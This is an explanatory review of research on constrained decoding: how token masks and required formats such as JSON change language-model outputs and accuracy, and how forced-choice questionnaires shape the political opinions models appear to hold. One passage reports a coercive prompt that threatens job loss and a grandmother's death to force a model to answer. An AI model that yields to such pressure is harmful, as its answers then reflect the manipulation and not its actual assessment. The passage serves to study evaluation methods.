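Rejection sampling can be very slow. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for test files for the database SQLite, and only 2 of 500 outputs satisfied the grammar. Calculating $c$ directly is also hard, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. Nie and colleagues prove that for general grammars this is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

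Park and colleagues named the task of sampling from the conditional distribution grammar-aligned decoding, and proposed an approximation called ASAp. It begins as ordinary masking, with every allowed token's $c$ set to 1. After each output, it uses the probability that the mask removed along the way to lower its estimates of $c$. After drawing 00000, for example, it lowers its estimate for a first digit of 0, which hardly ever leads to a valid string, so the next output will probably start with 1. The estimates converge on the true values, but this can take thousands of outputs. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 outputs from ASAp were further from the conditional distribution than those from plain masking.

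Their own method starts with a masked output, cuts it at a random point and regenerates the rest under the mask. It accepts or rejects the new version by comparing the two versions' probabilities under the unmasked model and how likely masking was to produce each. The simplest variant always regenerates from scratch. In the example with two openings, again with a single valid completion for each, masking proposes B in 10% of rounds, and the method always accepts a move from A to B. Masking proposes A in 90% of rounds, but the method accepts a move from B to A only 1% of the time. It therefore moves from A to B with probability 10% per round and from B to A with probability 0.9%, so in the long run it is at A in 0.9/10.9 of rounds, which is the correct 8%.

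*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes masking and ASAp as two settings of one algorithm that differ in how far they go back after an invalid token. Masking goes back one token and ASAp returns to the beginning, while the paper's own method usually stops somewhere in between.

This resampling takes time. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model to predict $c$ from the state of the checker and the candidate token, using 1,000 unmasked outputs for each grammar. Averaged over the grammars tested, the full version's divergence from the conditional distribution was four to five times lower than that of masking. It took at most 1.25 times as long, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the language model itself to produce better outputs under it, so it changes the weights as well as the decoder.

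The problem also affects diffusion language models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) shows that even if each round samples exactly from the valid possibilities, the finished outputs still deviate from the conditional distribution.

### Why a mask cannot lower the probability of a valid correct answer

The distortions described so far seem to imply that masking can make answers worse. Yet Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that under certain conditions it cannot reduce accuracy. Let $x$ be the prompt, $r$ the model's reasoning, and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the tokens of the correct answer. Without a mask, the model produces this answer with probability

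$$P(y \mid x, r) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, r, y_{<t})$$

If the answer satisfies the constraint, the mask never blocks any of its tokens. It only divides each factor by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens at that point, so

$$P_C(y \mid x, r) = \frac{P(y \mid x, r)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(y \mid x, r)$$

Each $Z_t$ is a sum of probabilities, so neither it nor the product of all the $Z_t$ can exceed 1. If the mask blocks a token that the model might have produced at any step of the answer, the product is below 1 and the correct answer becomes more likely. For example, if an answer has probability 0.2 and the factors are 0.5 and 0.8, its probability rises to 0.2/(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5.

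However, Reddy and colleagues derive the same division for every valid output, right or wrong, and each output has its own product. Suppose that in the example with two openings, the valid output starting with B is correct and the one starting with A is wrong. Without a mask, their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.009, and invalid outputs account for the remaining 89%. Masking leaves the correct answer at 0.1 and raises the wrong one to 0.9. The theorem holds because the correct answer has not become less likely, but the wrong answer has gone from about one-eleventh as likely as the correct one to nine times as likely.

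### What the proof assumes

The constraint must allow the correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues call such a constraint sound, but Bhat and colleagues call a checker sound if it lets nothing invalid through and complete if it blocks nothing valid. The proof requires a grammar that includes the correct answer and a checker that is complete in Bhat and colleagues' sense, at least for the tokens of that answer.

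*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (Li, Zhang and Lv, 2026) describes a system that violated this condition. Its model stopped calling tools when the developers switched on a JSON schema, although the weights, prompts and tool definitions stayed the same. The software had compiled the schema into a mask that blocked the tokens needed for a tool call. When a question required looking something up, the model therefore could not do so, and it produced a well-formed reply without the lookup.

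The prompt must also be the same with and without the mask. The mask often comes with an instruction to use JSON, and that instruction changes $P$ itself. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy that models lose under required formats to such instructions.

The proof also holds the reasoning $r$ fixed, so it does not cover a mask that prevents the model from writing any reasoning. This is easy to overlook because a grammar determines where an output ends as well as which tokens it may contain. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) therefore compares the usual masked and unmasked conditions with a third, in which the model has no mask but must stop after one line. In one test, stopping early lowered accuracy by 20 points and adding the mask raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the usual two conditions would have shown almost no effect.

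A less obvious assumption is that the decoder samples from the full masked distribution. Suppose the correct token has probability 0.2, a valid wrong token has 0.5, and many improbable invalid tokens share the remaining 0.3. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.6 keeps the first two, so the decoder picks the correct token 29% of the time. If the mask is applied before top-p sampling, the wrong token's probability rises to 0.71, which exceeds the threshold by itself, so the decoder never picks the correct token. Greedy decoding does not have this problem, and the mask does not change its output if the unmasked model's most probable token is valid at every step.

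Finally, the grader must count a correct answer in the wrong format as wrong. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a correct JSON answer wrapped in a markdown code block. They concede that marking it as a failure may seem harsh, but they do so because the prompt did not ask for a code block and the grammar does not allow one. If the grader accepted such replies, the mask would be blocking a correct answer and the proof would no longer apply.

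### The same mask under two ways of grading

An invented example shows how much depends on the grader. A model is asked whether 91 is prime. The correct answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13. With probability 0.7, the model answers in prose and gets it right. With probability 0.3, it opens a JSON object and is right only 40% of the time, perhaps because it has no room for working. A developer then adds a mask that allows only JSON, so the model has to open with a brace.

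| How the grader marks a reply | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|
| Correct only if right and in JSON | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Correct if right in any format | 0.82 | 0.40 |

Without the mask, the model gives a correct answer in JSON with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The mask divides this by 0.3, the probability of the opening brace, which gives 0.40. Accuracy more than triples, which is consistent with the proof. But the prose answers were also correct, so a grader who accepts correct answers in any format would have given the unmasked model 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82. For this grader, the mask cuts accuracy by more than half and raises wrong answers from 18% of replies to 60%.

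The first row is the one to use when a program discards any reply it cannot parse, and the second when a student reads the replies. Reporting both is safer, because an evaluator who reports only the first would miss the correct answers that the mask has replaced with wrong ones.

Grammar-aligned decoding would not help in this case. If every reply that starts with a brace ends up as valid JSON, conditioning on valid JSON by discarding the prose replies gives the same result as masking, with 40% correct and 60% wrong. Accuracy falls because the model is worse at answering in JSON. Reddy and colleagues propose letting the model write an unconstrained draft first, then applying the mask with the draft in the prompt. The draft changes the model's probabilities before the mask is applied, which no correction for $c$ can do.

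### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

Nguyen and colleagues divide constraints into three types by what they rule out. A *format constraint* fixes only the structure of the output. Their version requires a JSON object with an answer field that can hold any text, so it should exclude no answer.

A *validity constraint* also rules out answers that cannot be right given the task. For a maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it allows only those numbers. In another task, the model has to join the last letters of four names, so the constraint requires exactly four letters. Given "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", one model correctly listed o, y, a and a in its working but then wrote "oya". With the constraint, the extracted answer became "oyaa".

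A validity constraint can thus correct an answer as well as its layout, because it adds information about the task. However, it can only rule out answers of the wrong kind. A model that misread one of the names would still produce four letters, and its mistake would be harder to notice than a three-letter answer. The constraint must also match what the task requires. Janghoon Lee notes that a list of permitted tool names limits the possible answers, and is most likely to remove the option of using no tool.

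A *reasoning constraint* restricts the reasoning before the answer, for example by forcing it to begin with "Let's think step by step". The proof does not cover this type because the reasoning differs between the two conditions. A reasoning constraint could reduce accuracy to zero by excluding every line of reasoning that leads to the correct answer, or make it perfect by allowing only those lines. Real constraints exclude some good reasoning and some bad, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the effect of such constraints cannot be predicted in general. Their experiments gave mixed results.

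Developers can mislabel a constraint's type. For example, a schema with a reasoning field followed by an answer field lets the model reason before it answers. Swapping the two fields changes more than the layout, because the model must then answer first, and any reasoning it writes afterwards cannot affect the answer.

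## Whether required formats make answers worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free-form replies from several language models with replies in JSON, XML and YAML. The models reasoned less accurately in the required formats, and stricter requirements caused larger losses. Each schema had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, so complicated schemas were not the cause. The company dottxt, which develops software for constrained decoding, objected in a reply called *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because the constrained and unconstrained conditions did not use equivalent prompts. If so, the prompts might have caused the losses, rather than the constraint.

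Later experiments have separated the request for a format from its enforcement, but they disagree about which of the two does the damage.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Lee and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. Each model answered with no required format, then with a prompt that requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, then with the same prompt and a token mask.

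In the open-weight models, the format request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of model, task and format they examined. In 36 of those 39, the loss appeared before they turned on the mask.

The average loss of 1.6 points is a poor guide to how enforcing a format with a mask will affect a particular model. For maths in JSON, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points without a mask and 22.8 with one. For maths in LaTeX, Nemotron 3 Nano lost 24.7 points without a mask but only 4.2 with one.

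Lee and colleagues gave credit for correct answers even when the model ignored the required format. In the maths test, the average loss was 10.1 points when a program extracted the answers, but the program missed many correct answers embedded in markup. When a language model compared each reply with the right answer instead, the loss fell to 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss came from scoring errors.

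On the writing tasks, the judge might similarly have disliked the LaTeX commands rather than the prose, so Lee and colleagues removed the markup and had the judge score the text again. Qwen3-32B's loss grew from 6.8 to 7.8 points. Qwen3-8B's loss shrank from 13.7 to 10.1 points, so markup may explain some of that loss but not most of it. Removing the markup does not correct for any length bias in the judge.

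The paper's flip rates need more caution. Of the questions that a model had answered correctly in free text, it got 24.1% wrong when the prompt requested a format, and 25.9% wrong when the mask was also applied. But the models ran at temperature 1.0 and answered each question once per condition, so some of these flips may come from random sampling, and without repeated free-text runs there is no way to tell how many.

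Free-text accuracy was 61.5%, so a flip rate of 24.1% means that about 15 in every 100 questions went from right to wrong. Accuracy with the request was 57.3%, so about 11 in 100 must have gone from wrong to right. Random variation produces equal numbers in both directions, so it could account for most of the flips, but not for the difference between 15 and 11.

Flips were most common where the format changed the length of the reply most. The formatted reply was shorter in 71% of cases, and Lee and colleagues conclude that a format request can cut the visible working short. That is plausible, but replies to hard questions probably vary more in length whatever the format, so part of the pattern may reflect how hard the questions are.

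The closed models did better. Asking for the format lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 5.2 points, but raised the scores of the newer GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast by one to three points. Most of the gains came from the logic puzzles, where the required structure seems to have made the models work through the clues more reliably.

GPT-5.4 nano was an exception. When Lee and colleagues enforced XML on it, its maths accuracy fell by 59 points. Instead of calculating, it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model on structured output in JSON only. A model can therefore handle a request for a format well and still fail when a decoder enforces it.

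### Enforcement with matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues addressed dottxt's objection by comparing results with and without the mask while keeping the prompt and expected format the same. They found that the mask raised accuracy. The table shows some of their results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, when the models had to write both their reasoning and their answer in JSON. The mask also required the answer to be a whole number.

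| Model | Readable JSON without mask | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2% | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.4% | 76.7% | 77.1% |

Gemma scored zero on arithmetic without the decoding mask because Nguyen and colleagues count correct answers in the wrong format as wrong, so the mask raised its score by fixing the format rather than improving its arithmetic. For models that already wrote readable JSON, the mask added between 0.4 and 3 points.

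Even the smaller gains come more from limiting the possible answers than from enforcing the format. When Qwen3-8B had to join the last letters of four names and answer in JSON, it scored 75.6% both without a mask and with one that enforced only the format. Requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 79.6%. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely before answering in JSON, the format mask again added nothing, while the four-letter rule added 17.4 points.

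These results are consistent with the proof that a mask cannot make a valid correct answer less likely. But because the scoring was so strict, they do not show that a person reading the replies would find more correct answers.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that the format itself can sharply reduce accuracy. Under a mask, Llama 3 8B joined the letters correctly 2% of the time when it had to reason inside JSON, and 71% of the time when it could reason freely first. Like Lee and colleagues, they attribute such gaps mainly to what the prompt asks for.

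In a small test on film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", and a mask that allowed only these two words barely changed accuracy. Another mask conflicted with the prompt by banning both words and offering synonyms such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy then fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points in the four models tested, although a synonym was available for every correct answer.

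### Two experiments in which enforcement did the damage

In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found nearly the opposite of Lee and colleagues' result, in an experiment with 200 GSM8K problems and five runs per condition.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

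Requesting JSON improved the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.2 points but Llama's by 25.3. Verma calls the gpt-oss result noisy, so the evidence against enforcement comes largely from one model.

A mask does not always lower Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy that much. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) reports that the same model scored 79.5% on GSM8K under a mask, with a schema that had a reasoning field as well as an answer field. Verma's chapter does not print its schema. If that schema had no reasoning field, the mask would have stopped Llama from working through the problem, which it could still do when the prompt only asked for JSON. This is a guess, since the two studies also differed in their prompts and selection of problems, but it would reconcile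 the 25-point loss with the proof, which holds the reasoning fixed.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters did short synthetic tasks, first with a prompt that requested JSON and then under a mask that allowed only an answer field. The share of correct answers fell from 19.7% without the mask to 11.0% with it. But a program could not read many of the unmasked replies, and the share of replies that were both correct and valid fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%.

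In the two-step arithmetic task, whether accuracy rose or fell depended on the scoring. It fell from 32.2% to 5.3% if correct answers in the wrong format counted, and rose from 3.3% to 5.3% if they didn't. A person reading the replies would therefore have lost most of the correct answers, while a program that needs the right format would have gained a few. The program would also have received many more wrong answers that fitted the schema. Across all the tasks, the share of such replies rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

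Ray's calendar experiment is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a request for a meeting into a JSON object with the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. All 200 objects fitted the schema with or without the mask, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with the mask. Of the 104 errors under the mask, 102 were in the duration alone. For example, the model booked 180 minutes when the request was for 30.

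A mask that blocked only schema-breaking tokens would have had almost nothing to block and could hardly have lowered accuracy, so something else probably changed. Decoding engines often fix the order of fields or the spacing between them, although JSON leaves both free, and either restriction could push a small model into text that it handles badly. Ray did not test this, but another of the small models, SmolLM2, scored differently under two engines that enforced the same schema, so the choice of engine can affect scores.

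### Finding no effect and showing that there is none

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference, which is a set of methods for working out whether one thing influences another or merely varies with it. They derived five possible causal structures, which differ in whether the instruction, the output format, both or neither influences what the model writes, and then examined GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks. Ordinary metrics suggested that structured output helped in some scenarios, hurt in others and made no difference in the rest, but the causal analysis found no effect in 43 of the 48 scenarios.

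The format may not be the cause of every difference in accuracy, but a test with too little data can miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that formats are harmless. In *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini solved 95 of 100 school maths problems in free text and 87 in XML, a difference that was not statistically significant. That result does not rule out a real loss of eight points, which few developers would accept.

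Showing that a format is safe requires choosing the largest acceptable loss and collecting enough data to rule out a larger one. If the limit is two points and a fifth of the answers flip between right and wrong across conditions, a 95% interval of plus or minus two points requires about 1,900 questions, even when the true difference is zero.

The analysis also depends on assumptions, including one of the three constraints from which Yuan and colleagues derived their causal structures. They treat the instruction and the format as separate possible causes, so a loss caused by the words "reply in JSON" would presumably be attributed to the instruction. That distinction is sensible for finding the mechanism, but a developer who needs JSON usually has to ask for it. The 43 scenarios all concern GPT-4o, and the result may not hold for other models. In further tests, OpenAI's reasoning model o3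 was less sensitive to format than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Accuracy also stays the same when a model switches between equally good answers. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 44 models had to give one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree."

In that paper, answers moved towards the most common choice when the prompt requested a machine-readable format. A measure of how unusual each model's answers were among the 44 fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits on average, which makes the typical answer about 16% more common. Only six models changed clearly when considered individually, all towards the common answer, and the model with the most unusual answers changed most. None of the answers were wrong, so an accuracy test would not have detected the shift.

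### What could reconcile the results

Whether the model had room to reason explains much of the disagreement. Fan gave GPT-4o hard competition maths problems with JSON schemas of different sizes. The model solved 17.0% with a schema that held only the answer, and 58.7% when the schema also had a field for reasoning. The second result was slightly above the 56.3% it solved in free text. Both schemas required JSON, so JSON alone cannot explain the difference between them.

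More structure is not always better. Fan's largest schema had separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach, steps with verification, and answer. To test whether these extra demands were the problem, Fan wrote a prose prompt that asked for the same content without any format.

| Model | Short free-text prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Same content in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
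| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

For Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, the detailed instructions lowered scores by 8 to 9 points, and putting the content in JSON lowered them by another 19 to 28. Haiku's loss came mostly from a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply, which cut off 49% of its JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, it scored 84.0%, less than five points below its free-text score. Lee and colleagues also allowed 8,192 tokens, which may be why they found no loss for Haiku. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely improved the model's score.

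Fan argues that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity, so only models near their limits suffer. This fits the losses in small models, but Fan has no direct measure of capacity. Haiku and Sonnet solved about the same share of problems in free text, and Fan infers Sonnet's greater capacity partly from its shorter solutions. Two later reruns also complicate the claim that Sonnet is immune. Its score with the largest schema fell from 93% to 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the provider's systems. That may be right, but whether Sonnet appears immune still depends on which run is used.

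The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference that is suggestive but could be chance. So there is some evidence, but not yet much, that required formats can make even stronger models' answers worse.

Scoring can produce differences as large as any of these. Verma scored one fixed set of maths replies with three programs for extracting the final answer, and accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4%. In an early run of Verma's format experiment, Qwen3-8B's free-text accuracy was 27.2%, far below its usual 92% or so, because the model's thinking mode was on and most replies ran out of tokens before the answer. This error could have made free text look much worse than JSON.

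### Field names as instructions

The name of a JSON field can affect the value that follows, even if the developer meant it only as a label for the software that reads the output. The model produces text from left to right, so the name is already in the context when the model writes the value. With a mask, the decoder forces that exact name into the reply, even if the model would otherwise have written something else.

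Le tested whether the wording of the reasoning field's name affects accuracy. The neutral version called the field `steps`, while the other called it "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The fields, their order and the decoding engine stayed the same. Le also varied the name in the prompt's description of the schema separately from the name the decoder enforced. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for four of the seven models.

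| Model | Neutral name in both | Long name in decoder only | Long name in prompt only | Long name in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

Changing the field name in the decoder but not in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 7.8 points and lowered Llama 3.2 3B's by 12.1. Llama's drop may have more to do with the mismatch than with the wording, because the same model gained 8 points when the prompt and decoder both used the long name. The two names usually match in practice, and six of the seven models improved when both were the long one.

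The evidence is weaker on a harder maths test, where most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance. Some effects also depended on the decoder's settings. With the long name in the decoder, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 6.4 points on GSM8K under greedy decoding but lost 13.4 when Le sampled at temperature 0.8. Le also tried only one long name. Testing a name of the same length with no instruction in it would help show whether the models respond to the meaning or just to an odd piece of text.

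A model can give different answers under two schemas that a program would treat as equivalent. An evaluator who compares a format with free text should therefore keep the field names fixed and report them along with the prompt.

### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

If a format does harm by interfering with the reasoning, letting the model finish reasoning before the format applies should help. The simplest way is to have the model answer in free text, then use a second call to put the answer into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons, by 6.8 points on average, and significantly worsened it in two. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before a single formatted reply helped in 43 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but hurt in 11.

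Writing benefited less consistently. Using two calls cut the LaTeX penalty from 6.8 points to 0.5 for Qwen3-32B, but only from 13.7 to 6.1 for Qwen3-8B. The scratchpad did not close the gap and sometimes widened it. This makes sense if the scratchpad helps by letting the model settle on an answer in advance, since an essay has no short answer to settle on.

Fan got similar results for maths by telling the model, in a single prompt, to reason first and then write JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% (89.0% in free text), and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7% (59.6% in free text). The models evidently still had most of their ability to solve the problems when the format lowered their scores.

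Reddy and colleagues' draft conditioning adds a mask to the second step, an arrangement Lee and colleagues also tested. When Qwen3-8B had to produce JSON in one step, with a mask and a full description of the format, its score fell by 16.7 points in maths, 12.3 in science and 11.9 on logic puzzles. When it wrote a free draft first, its score fell by 2.0 points in maths and rose by 4.9 in both science and logic puzzles.

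The draft came from the same free-text prompt as the baseline, so removing the harm from formatting could at best have brought accuracy back to the free-text level. Where accuracy rose above that level, the second call must have done something more, perhaps supplying an answer where the draft had none or making an existing one easier for the scoring program to find. Some of the "recovery" from two calls may therefore have little to do with format.

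Two calls also roughly double the number of tokens. CRANE, a method by Banerjee and colleagues (2025), avoids this by switching modes within a single reply. It extends the grammar with rules that leave room for reasoning before the structured part. Banerjee and colleagues also proved that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, meaning those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve. A model answering without reasoning tokens therefore cannot do a calculation whose number of successive steps grows with the size of the problem. Writing out its reasoning lets the model carry intermediate results forward.

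In-Writing, an earlier method by Nguyen and colleagues, lets the model write without constraints until it produces a token that would normally end the reply. The decoder then switches on the mask and makes the model add its answer in JSON, which takes fewer than 15 extra tokens. In matched experiments, Nguyen and colleagues compared In-Writing with reasoning inside JSON and with a two-call version, using masks in all three. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

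| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | In-Writing | Two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4% | 75.8% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |

The weaker models gained most from reasoning freely, and Gemma gained nothing. In-Writing did at least as well as two calls for all four models, even though the second call went to Qwen3-32B, a larger model that could have solved many of the problems itself. But on the four-name task, Qwen3-8B scored higher when it reasoned inside JSON (79.6%) than when it reasoned freely, with either In-Writing (76.4%) or two calls (73.5%).

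## Forced choices and the opinions a model appears to hold

An evaluator can tell when a required format lowers a model's maths score because every problem has a right answer. Questions about politics and values have no agreed answers to check against, so when a model picks "agree" from a list, it is harder to tell whether the format changed the response. The model may have said the same thing without the list, or the list may have produced a stance that it would never have stated unprompted.

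### Three ways to give a model a questionnaire

Researchers often borrow questionnaires written for people. A popular one is the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place them on two scales from −10 to 10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

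The most obvious method is to list the options in the prompt and tell the model to pick one. Alternatively, the evaluator can read the probabilities the model assigns to the option labels, such as "A" to "D", as the first token, without generating a reply. A third method is to let the model write freely and have a person or another model judge which side the text takes.

First-token reading constrains the answer most. Suppose a model would begin 90% of its replies with "As", as in "As an AI, I have no personal opinions". It gives the labels for the four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", probabilities of 1%, 6%, 2% and 1%. The evaluator discards the model's usual response and rescales the four label probabilities to sum to one, as a token mask would. The model now appears to choose "disagree" 60% of the time, although it would open with that label in only 6% of its replies.

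*Questionnaire modelling*, a method described in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), avoids some of this distortion. The prompt contains a person's answers to other questions, and the model predicts that person's next yes or no. With so many examples, nearly all the probability falls on valid answers. But the model is predicting someone else's opinion, and the paper warns that a large model with a low bias score on this task may still be biased without the examples.

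### What forcing did to earlier models

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the standard demonstration of the problem. It found 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts meant to make the model pick exactly one option. When ten models were given the test without any such instruction, four never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant gave one for only 75.8% of the propositions. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, 63% argued both sides and only 6% were outright refusals.

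Röttger and colleagues next tried four prompts meant to force an answer, from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if the model didn't comply. The two GPT-3.5 models gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while the two GPT-4 models hardly ever did. Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped when the prompt added threats.

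Small changes in wording also shifted the results. When the prompt asked how Mistral 7B "perceives" each proposition instead of asking for its "perspective", its position moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5) (the first number is the economic score). That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020. Still, Mistral and GPT-3.5 both stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

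In the last experiment, these two models wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition, whereas random instability would have produced switches in both directions. The writing prompts also demanded a clear stance, so the difference did not come from letting the models stay neutral. The models may have tended to agree when choosing from a list, or to disagree when writing, but the experiment does not show which.

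*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested first-token reading by comparing a model's most probable first token with the answer in its written reply. The study gave six models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten different orders. For Llama 2, the two answers disagreed 66.2% of the time in the 7B version and 13.3% in the 70B version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The 7B version refused up to 51.4% of the questions in writing, while its first-token probabilities usually still favoured an option. Many mismatches also occurred on questions that the models did answer.

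One prompt included a sample question to show the format, with "Answer: C" underneath. Under the first-token method, Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time with this prompt, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found written answers more robust to changes in the question, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens already matched its text.

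### Whether the gap persists

Recent models still give different answers in different formats. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, about contentious issues in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models answered on a five-point scale and in up to 50 words of free text. Three of the ten scored all the free-text answers without being told which model had written them. In the seven open-weight models, the two answers fell on the same political side in 70.6% of cases, with a correlation of 0.58.

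Some of the remaining 29.4% must be scoring error. People who rated 200 of the free-text answers put them on the same side as the model judges only 80.5% of the time, so even a model with identical views in both formats would have scored well below 100%. The correlation also doesn't cover the three closed models. This experiment differs too much from Röttger and colleagues' to show whether the gap has narrowed.

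The format also affects how easily rewording a question changes a model's stance. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, for example using "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". The open-weight models changed sides in 24.0% of pairs on the five-point scale, but in only 9.8% in free text. For the closed models, the rates were 7.3% and 1.2%. The free-text figures depend on the judge. Using one judge alone, the open-weight rate would have been 20.5%.

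However, eight of the ten models shifted more in free text than on the scale when the question contained a political assumption, such as "How does immigration depress wages and take jobs from American workers?" The wording of such a question encourages the model to explain the supposed fact, so the stance of a written answer can also come from the prompt.

The experiment offers some support for the idea that models tend to agree with whatever they read in a list. On average, the open-weight models agreed with the statements from both political sides on about a fifth of the topic-country combinations, compared with 8.7% for the closed models.

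Reasoning before answering may widen the gap between first-token readings and written answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compared first-token readings on the Political Compass Test with a procedure in which the model first wrote an answer and then chose the matching option. Ordinary written answers put the models 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than first-token readings did, but these differences could be due to chance. When Qwen 3 models used their thinking mode, the differences were 1.91 and 1.54 points. These figures are rough because only 12 prompt configurations per model matched exactly. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had switched reasoning off in the closed models, so their results may not hold for people who use those models with reasoning on.

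### Selection by refusal

If a model declines some questions, its average opinion comes only from the questions it answered. Let $r$ be the share it refused, $m$ the average of the answers it gave, and $u$ the average of the answers it would have given to the rest. The average over all questions is

$$\mu = (1-r)\,m + r\,u$$

The evaluator knows $r$ and $m$ but not $u$. Trying the lowest and highest possible values of $u$ gives the range in which $\mu$ must lie.

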